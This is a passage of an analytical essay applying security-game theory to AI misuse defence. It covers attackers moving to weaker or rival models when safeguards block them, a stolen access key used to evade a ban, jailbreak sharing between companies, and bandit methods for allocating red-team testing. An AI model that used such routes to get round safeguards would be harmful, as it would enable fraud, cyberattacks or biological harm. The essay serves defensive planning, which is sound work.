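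| Total coverage | Loss through the developer's model | Loss to the world | Loss to the world if there were no other system |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 1.0 | 28.6 | 28.6 | 28.6 |
| 1.2 | 22.9 | 22.9 | 22.9 |
| 1.3 | 0 | 20.0 | 20.0 |
| 1.65 | 0 | 20.0 | 10.0 |

Raising coverage from 1.0 to 1.3 is worthwhile for everyone because it reduces the world's loss by 8.6. Any coverage beyond 1.3 is wasted as long as the other system remains available. But the developer's own records would show misuse disappearing as coverage reached 1.3, even though the last small increase had only sent the attacker to the other system.

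Bier's warning that a target can be too secure also applies to moves between systems. The criminal in the example gains 17.1 under the plan designed for him and commits fraud, causing a loss of 5.7. If he could use another system to commit a cyberattack that would succeed half the time, the attack would be worth 20 to him, so he would leave and cause a loss of 20. Had the developer kept coverage at a third for fraud and a half for cyber, the criminal would have had no reason to leave, and the loss would have been 6.7. Nobody knows the real numbers well enough to justify weakening a safeguard for this reason, but a developer can't assume that driving away malicious users makes everybody else safer.

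### Evidence on displacement

We have much less evidence on how often this happens than we would need to support the argument. Apart from one case of distillation, all the misuse Anthropic found involved its weaker Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models rather than its strongest models, the Fable and Mythos classes. We would expect this pattern if strong safeguards pushed attackers towards weaker models. However, Claude Fable 5 was available to the public for only about two of the nine months in question, and Anthropic may have missed some misuse. Attackers may also prefer the weaker models because they are cheaper.

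OpenAI builds a mild form of displacement into its products. When GPT-5.6's safeguards block a prompt, OpenAI offers users of ChatGPT and its coding tool an easy way to retry it on a less capable model. This mostly helps honest users whose requests look suspicious. An attacker can also retry, and OpenAI then has to hope that the weaker model adds little to what the attacker could already do. OpenAI can observe this switch, unlike a move to another company, so it could check whether misuse of its older models rises after it strengthens the safeguards on a new one.

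Some attackers don't need to switch AI companies to get around a ban. One ShinyHunters affiliate stole an AI access key from a victim's software supplier and used it for about three weeks to attack other organisations, so the key's owner would have looked responsible.

Other attackers can partly do without AI. Antoniuk (2026), in *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT*, describes how the Russian campaign set up a fake research centre and hired people in Latin America. The hires apparently didn't know who was behind the centre, and they wrote much of what it published. Closing the campaign's ChatGPT accounts would have slowed it down, but it would still have had its researchers.

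The value of the alternative model therefore differs between types of attacker. A slightly worse model is nearly as good for a propagandist with a staff of writers or a fraudster who needs fluent emails. But the gap between the best model and the next one could matter a lot to a novice who hopes to make a pathogen, at least until the next one catches up. So displacement probably wastes more of the red-teaming effort on fraud than of the effort on biology. If so, that is a reason to move some testing towards biology, in addition to the reasons based on severity.

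### When several companies defend

If attackers can choose between companies, each company's best plan depends on what the others do. Game theorists have extended security games to cover several defenders, each with its own targets and priorities. *Multidefender Security Games* (2015) notes that earlier work often treated multiple defenders as a team, even though deciding separately frequently gives them conflicting incentives.

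The harm-seeker can easily create this conflict. Suppose two companies have identical models and a coverage of 1 each, and there is no third system. He is equally likely to use either model, so each company expects to lose 14.3. If the first company raises its coverage to 1.1, he goes to the other. The first company's loss falls to zero, but the total stays at 28.6.

A further 0.1 would now reduce the total loss to 25.7, but only if it went to the second company. The first company has no selfish reason to help, because the attacker would again be indifferent between the two companies, and the first company's expected loss would go back up from zero to 12.9.

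Real companies have some reasons to behave better than this. A disaster involving one company's model could lead to regulation or public anger that affects all of them, and most people who work on safeguards presumably care about harm wherever it happens. Anthropic shares intelligence from its investigations with industry partners when it considers this appropriate. Still, a company that pays for a month of virologists' time gets credit only for improving its own safeguards.

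*Coordinating Followers to Reach Better Equilibria* (2021) studies one remedy, in a game based on work by Gan, Elkind and Wooldridge (2018). Several defenders patrol overlapping areas without consulting each other, and each suffers only when an attack succeeds in its own area. If two defenders independently cover the same target half the time, it is unguarded a quarter of the time. With a shared timetable, the same patrols could cover it constantly. A coordinator can reduce this waste by promising to reimburse a defender for part of its losses at particular targets, which encourages the defender to concentrate on others.

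Red teams waste effort in a similar way. Suppose 100 jailbreak techniques work on two companies' models, and each company's testers find a random half of them. Together they will find about 75, including about 25 that both teams find. If they divided the search and shared the results, they could find all 100 with the same effort. This would save the most effort on universal jailbreaks, which take a lot of work to find and may work on more than one company's model, and the least on weaknesses that come from one company's own classifiers.

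Reimbursement for losses would be hard to arrange in AI, since nobody can reliably estimate the harm from a jailbreak. It would be simpler for an outside body to pay for the testing directly. The UK AI Security Institute already does something like this. It tests models from several companies and doesn't benefit when an attacker moves from one to another. Such a body can spend its time on the weakest model, where testing does the most good in the two-company example and where the stronger company has the least reason to pay for it.

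Sharing jailbreak reports also carries risks. A report of a jailbreak that works on five models contains instructions for attacking all five, and each additional recipient makes a leak more likely. If one company repairs the weakness in a day and another takes a month, the slower one is exposed for longer than if nobody had circulated the report. The companies would have to agree on repair deadlines as well as on what to share.

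Even without sharing, several defenders may never settle on a stable division of effort. *Multi-defender Security Games with Schedules* (2023) studies defenders who choose between schedules that each cover a group of targets, as a patrol route does. There may then be no equilibrium, meaning that at least one defender would always gain by changing its plan. If defenders can always cover just part of a group, an equilibrium does exist, and with two defenders an efficient algorithm can find it. This is close to the condition under which Korzhyk and colleagues found that a single defender's plan works whether or not attackers are watching. For AI companies, it is a modest argument for hiring testers by category, because a contractor who will only test biology and cyber as a package can't be assigned to just one of them.

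None of this helps with open-weight models that people have already downloaded. When a rival shares a jailbreak, a company can fix its own model but not the copies on other people's computers. If one of those copies is worth 20 to the harm-seeker, the companies together can't reduce the loss below 20. Once they reach that point, money for biological safeguards would probably do more good outside the models, for instance in checking who orders dangerous genetic material.

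## Changing the division of effort as evidence comes in

A developer can revise its division of effort every week after a release, as test results and misuse reports come in, so getting the first division right is less important. But the evidence depends partly on where the developer has been looking, and some attackers may want it to look elsewhere.

### Repeated games and regret

In a repeated security game, the defender chooses its coverages, an attacker responds, and the defender learns something from the attack before choosing again. Balcan, Blum and colleagues (2015), in *Commitment Without Regrets*, studied a version in which the type of attacker can change each round, in whatever order is worst for the defender.

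Researchers judge a learning method by its regret, which here means the total payoff that the best fixed division would have earned against the same attackers, minus what the method earned. If a developer loses 30 points a week for 50 weeks and the best fixed division would have lost 25 a week, its regret is 250. A "no-regret" method is one whose average regret per round shrinks towards zero as the game goes on.

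The first method is for a defender that learns the attacker's type after each attack. It starts with a finite list of candidate divisions, at or near the points where some type of attacker would switch targets. One of these candidates is always nearly as good as the best division overall. After each attack, the method calculates how well every candidate would have done against that attacker, and raises the chance of using the more successful ones in the next round.

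The second method is for a defender that sees only which target the attacker chose. In each period, the defender spends a few rounds on divisions that help to reveal the attackers' types. In the earlier example with a criminal and a harm-seeker, both choose cyber if biology has all the coverage, so the developer can't tell them apart. Under the equalised division, the criminal chooses fraud and the harm-seeker chooses biology or cyber, so the target reveals the type.

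With n targets, k attacker types, T rounds and payoffs between −1 and 1, the regret is at most a constant times

√(T n² k log(nk)) if the defender learns the type, or

T^(2/3) n k log^(1/3)(nk) if it sees only the target.

The guarantee holds only if the defender knows every possible type and its payoffs in advance, and each attacker observes the coverages exactly and chooses his best target. In the second case, the order of attackers also can't depend on what the defender has done. The list of types matters most. If it is unrestricted, then for any number of rounds there is a game in which every method has an average regret of at least half a point per round. A developer that starts with no idea who its attackers are therefore can't count on learning a good division of effort from experience.

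Learning can also be very slow. With three targets, two types and a constant of 1, the first bound falls to 0.1 per round after about 3,200 rounds, and the second after about 387,000. At one round a week, the first would take 62 years. These are worst-case limits and a method may do much better in practice, but they guarantee little to a developer that releases a new model every few months. The bounds also compare the method with the best fixed division. If a new capability makes biological attacks much easier halfway through the year, the best fixed division for the whole year might be poor in both halves.

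*Online Learning in Stackelberg Security Games with Time-Varying Attack Intensities* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) allows several attackers in each round, each of whom can hit several targets. This is closer to AI misuse, where one universal jailbreak may work in several harm categories. The method requires only the defender's total payoff from each round, yet its regret grows no faster than √T. Halving the average regret therefore takes four times as many rounds, compared with eight times under Balcan and colleagues' second bound. Chen and colleagues prove that no method can improve on √T in their model. However, the defender still has to know the attackers' payoffs, and the method has been tested only in numerical simulations.

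### Exploring on patrol

The multi-armed bandit problem is a simpler way to describe learning while allocating effort. The name comes from a gambler choosing between slot machines with unknown odds. Playing the machine that has paid best so far is called exploiting, and trying the others to learn their odds is called exploring.

One common method scores each option by adding a bonus for uncertainty to its average result so far. In a standard version, the bonus is √(3 log t / 2n), where t is the number of rounds so far and n is the number spent on that option. Suppose a red team has spent 90 days on cyber and found something on half of them, and 10 days on biology and found something on one. Cyber scores 0.50 + 0.28 = 0.78, and biology scores 0.10 + 0.83 = 0.93. The team should test biology next, because it knows so little about that category.

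Poaching is a good setting for studying such methods because it happens constantly. Perrault and colleagues report that rangers at Murchison Falls remove more than a thousand snares a year and record their routes and where they found the snares. PAWS learned from records like these, and counter-terrorism has no comparable records.

A park that patrols only where its records show poaching can take a long time to find its worst areas. *Dual-Mandate Patrols* (Xu, Bondi and colleagues, 2020) used a simulator built from real poaching data and found that rangers would need six years of records to identify the ten most important of 100 areas. The researchers first planned to send patrols wherever the predictions were least certain, but conservation experts told them that rangers couldn't patrol just to gather data, because they also had to stop poaching.

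Their method, LIZARD, is therefore designed to learn without giving up many good patrols. It adds up results area by area, assumes that a longer search never finds less, and uses results from one area to improve its estimates for others with similar terrain and wildlife. Rangers tend to visit areas where they expect to find snares, so a method that counts their past visits as its own exploration may spend its first weeks in places that rangers had good reason to avoid. LIZARD uses the results of those visits but ignores their number when it calculates the exploration bonus.

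Xu and colleagues tested LIZARD on simulations based on patrols in Srepok Wildlife Sanctuary in Cambodia. On a scale where 0 means following the old records and 100 means the best possible plan, LIZARD scored 80 after 200 days and 93 after 500, with one team and 25 areas. The best of the other three methods scored 57 after 500 days. However, the simulated poachers never reacted to the patrols. *Generative AI Against Poaching* (2025) notes that real patrols push poachers into neighbouring areas, and that old records lose their value as prices, staffing and land use change.

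### What a red team should count

Automated red teams already use bandit methods. In *RedTWIZ* (2025), an even split across harm categories had the lowest success rate of the methods tried. The best method explored widely at first and specialised later, and it beat one that favoured the most successful categories from early on. *Budgeted Attack Scheduling for LLM Red-Teaming* (2026) found that past success rates were a good guide to what to try first, but that fresh results mattered more once the defences changed. Forecasts can help too, though perhaps not by much. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) used them to choose which of two models should generate the test prompts. The choice was correct 63% of the time, compared with 54% for always choosing the model that won more often.

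All three reward finding successful attacks. That is reasonable within one category, where the developer wants to know which techniques work, but it can be badly wrong across categories, since ten easy findings in fraud may matter less than one in biology. A developer using a bandit method across categories should reward it for reducing the expected loss from the attacker's best option, which is the loss the defender tries to minimise in a security game.

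The earlier example with 100 expert-days shows what exploration might be worth on this measure. The developer believes that a day of testing closes 2% of the remaining weaknesses in every category, so it gives biology 73 days and cyber 27, and expects a loss of 23.3. Suppose it instead spends the first ten days checking whether the 2% figure is right for biology, and closes no weaknesses in that time. If the figure is right, the remaining 90 days leave a loss of 25.7, which is 2.4 more than under the original plan. If a day in biology closes only 1%, the original plan leaves a loss of 48.2, while a developer that had found this out would put all 90 days into biology and lose 40.7. Exploring is therefore worthwhile if there is more than about a one-in-four chance that testing in biology is half as productive as expected. The true threshold is lower, because testers also find weaknesses while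 they explore.

### Findings follow the testers

A team that looks mostly at cyber will find mostly cyber weaknesses. If it then uses its findings to decide where to look next, it may end up testing almost nothing else.

In *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (2017), Ensign, Friedler and colleagues explain this with an urn of red and black balls, one colour for each of two neighbourhoods. Each day, the police draw a ball, send an officer to the neighbourhood of that colour, and put the ball back. If the officer finds a crime, the police add another ball of the same colour. Suppose an officer finds a crime on 10% of visits to the first neighbourhood and 11% of visits to the second. In the long run, the second gets all the visits. If the rates are equal, the final split depends on chance and on the balls in the urn at the start, so the police never discover that the rates are equal.

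The drift is slow when the rates are this close. If the urn starts with ten balls of each colour, the first neighbourhood should still get about 41% of visits after 1,000 recorded crimes. But the rates for harm categories can differ much more. Suppose testers find something on half their days in cyber and a tenth of their days in biology. By the time they have 90 findings in cyber, biology's share of their time will have fallen from 50% to about 14%. They could be finding less in biology simply because the tests take longer, and when the attacker adapts, that can be a reason to do more of them.

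Reports from people outside the team weaken the loop, because they don't depend on where the team looked. Ensign and colleagues give a formula for this effect, with an example in which the first neighbourhood has 48% of the crime. That neighbourhood ends up with 46% of the visits if residents' reports get half the weight in the data, 29% if they get 5%, and only 9% if they get 1%. A developer should get plenty of outside reports about fraud, since victims complain. It will get very few about biology, so the loop could do the most damage there.

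Ensign and colleagues show that correcting the data before the system learns from it can prevent the runaway effect. For a red team, the simplest correction is to count findings per day of testing instead of total findings. The team also has to record days with no findings and keep testing every category a little so that the rates stay current. Even then, a low rate may mean that testers missed problems, just as rangers can miss well-hidden snares.

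### Attackers who mislead the developer

An attacker who knows that the defender is learning from him may try to mislead the defender. *Manipulating a Learning Defender and Ways to Counteract* (Gan, Guo and colleagues, 2019) gives an example with one guard and two targets. The defender loses 1 from a successful attack on either target. The attacker gains 3 from a success at target A, 1 from a success at target B, and nothing if the guard stops him.

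If the attacker behaves honestly, the defender learns these payoffs and guards A 75% of the time and B 25%. Either target is then worth 0.75 to him on average. He attacks A, and the defender loses 0.25 on average. If he instead acts from the start as if A were worth only 1, the defender concludes that he values the targets equally and splits the guard's time equally. He can then attack A without revealing his true payoffs, and he gains 1.5 on average, twice as much as before. The defender's average loss also doubles, to 0.5.

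Gan and colleagues prove that an attacker can always do best by misleading the defender into adopting its worst-case plan, the one it would choose if the game were zero-sum. The defender could have worked out this plan without learning anything about the attacker. The proof assumes that the learning period is short enough to ignore and that the attacker continues the deception afterwards.

The defender's main countermeasure is to commit in advance to how it will use what it learns. In the example, it could announce that whenever the attacker seems to value the targets equally, it will guard A 50% of the time and B only 49%, giving up a hundredth of its coverage. An attacker who really valued them equally would now attack B, so one who is pretending to must also attack B to stay convincing. That gains him only 0.51, less than the 0.75 he would get by being honest.

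If the defender has a list of possible attacker types, Gan and colleagues' algorithm quickly finds the best such policy. For each type, it calculates the ratio of the defender's payoff to what the defender would get if an attacker of that type were honest. The best policy makes the lowest of these ratios as high as possible, and no type gains by lying under it.

For a defender without a list, they suggest a rule based on quantal response. When what the defender has learned suggests that the attacker is indifferent between several targets, it steers him towards one at random, favouring those where an attack would do the defender less harm. This makes no difference to an honest attacker, but a liar may have to attack a target he doesn't want. In the example, the same lie would bring him 1.0 on average instead of 1.5, so he would still gain by lying, but less.

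In randomly generated games, the defender usually lost little by ignoring manipulation. The loss became large when the possible types always included one whose gain was exactly the defender's loss, because every other type could then imitate it. The best policy recovered most of that loss, and the quantal response rule usually recovered part of it. Haghtalab, Lykouris and colleagues (2022), in *Learning in Stackelberg Games with Non-myopic Agents*, study the same problem when the attacker accepts worse results now to mislead the defender and benefit later. They treat it as a bandit problem in which the learner must tolerate some misleading responses.

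Most people who misuse AI probably have little reason to mislead a developer in this way. A fraudster who holds back his best scam bears the whole loss but shares the benefit with every other fraudster. A state group with thousands of accounts is a more plausible manipulator. For instance, it could flood a developer with crude fraud attempts to draw reviewers away from cyber misuse. The developer could limit the damage by capping how much any linked group of accounts can change its estimates. For biology, it can plan for the worst case from the start, so that attackers can't improve their position by deceiving it.

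### VCAO and the search for software flaws

*VCAO* (Mishra, 2026) applies a repeated security game to finding flaws in an operating system before attackers do, a job much like red teaming. An AI model divides a budget of analysis time among parts of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system. Its tools include programs that scan the code for suspicious patterns and "fuzzers", which feed the software unusual inputs until something breaks.

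The game includes three types of attacker: advanced groups, opportunists and insiders. Each looks for the most valuable path from an entry point, such as a request from an ordinary program, to a goal, such as full control of the machine. An algorithm based on DOBSS chooses which parts of the code to search and which tools to use. After each round, the system updates its estimate of where the flaws are and solves the game again. It checks its findings in three stages before passing them to a person.

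Mishra compared the full system with six alternatives. The score is the number of confirmed flaws per unit of budget, weighted by severity.

| Method | Score | False alarms among findings sent to people |
|---|---:|---:|
| Equal time for every file | 0.31 | 42.7% |
| Most frequently changed files first | 0.39 | 38.2% |
| Fuzzing only | 0.42 | 31.4% |
| Code analysis only | 0.59 | 47.3% |
| Several AI agents, no game | 0.81 | 24.6% |
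| VCAO without a search for similar flaws | 1.02 | 15.3% |
| Full VCAO | 1.13 | 15.1% |

The full system scored 1.4 times as high as the AI agents without a game, but some of that gain comes from its other features. Mishra tested the game more directly by replacing it with a bandit method and keeping everything else. The score fell to 0.89, so the game made the system about 27% more productive. Removing the updates after each round reduced the score more, to 0.78.

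These results come from replaying 847 known flaws from 2019 to 2025 on old versions of Linux. The attackers were modeled rather than observed. Mishra also describes a mode for searching current versions but reports no count of new flaws found with it. The AI model's training data may have included descriptions of some of the 847 known flaws, which could have raised the scores of all the AI-based methods.

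VCAO is encouraging evidence that a team doing red teaming after release should revise its division of effort as results arrive. It is weaker evidence that modelling attackers improves the division further. Its setting is also easier than most harm categories, because a crash is quick, clear evidence of a flaw in a program, whereas a virologist may need days to judge whether an answer about a pathogen would work.

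### Giving defenders a head start

A developer can also change who gets a new model first. *The Oracle's Gambit* (Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues, 2026) models this choice as a game. The developer moves first and can release the model to everyone at once, give it to defenders some weeks before attackers, or withhold it from both. Defenders and attackers then race to find the same software flaws.

The defender has more to do than the attacker. It has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, and users then take about nine weeks to install it. The attacker only has to find the flaw and write an exploit, or work backwards from a patch the defender has shipped.

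Landolt and colleagues estimated how likely attackers and defenders are to complete a step in a given week with each of five successive AI models. Their estimates imply that with the newest, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, a defender takes about 10.2 weeks on average to ship a repair and an attacker takes about 7.1 weeks to build an exploit. With the previous model, Claude Opus 4.6, the attacker takes about 11.7 weeks. So the attacker usually finishes first when both sides have the new model, but the defender usually does when the attacker still has the previous one.

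This is why early access can matter more than the decision to release. When both sides moved together from GPT-4o, the oldest of the five models, to Mythos Preview, the defender's payoff rose only from −13.8 to −13.2. Giving Mythos Preview to the defender alone raised it to −9.5. With two flaws to race for, the developer's best choice was to give the defender a 24-week head start, which reduced the frequency of attacks by about a fifth. When Landolt and colleagues varied their estimates, giving the defender some head start was best in 80% to 95% of cases.

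The direction of this result is more convincing than the number of weeks. GPT-5.1, playing five security experts, estimated the chances of completing each step, and the researchers chose the penalty for delay. The analysis also leaves out rival companies, which could give attackers a similar AI model during the head start. Some real-world evidence suggests that defenders can use early access well. Mozilla used Mythos Preview to fix 271 flaws in its Firefox browser before the public release, roughly ten times as many as it had found with Opus 4.6.

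The same reasoning applies to the timing of red teaming after a release. If approved defenders can use a model's full cyber abilities and safeguards stop attackers from using them, the defenders' head start continues after the public gets the model, though a universal jailbreak would end it. Cyber testing may therefore be most valuable in the first few months, while defenders are still finding flaws and users are installing the fixes. Biological threats have no fix that most people can get within nine weeks, so safeguards against them have to hold for as long as the model is available.
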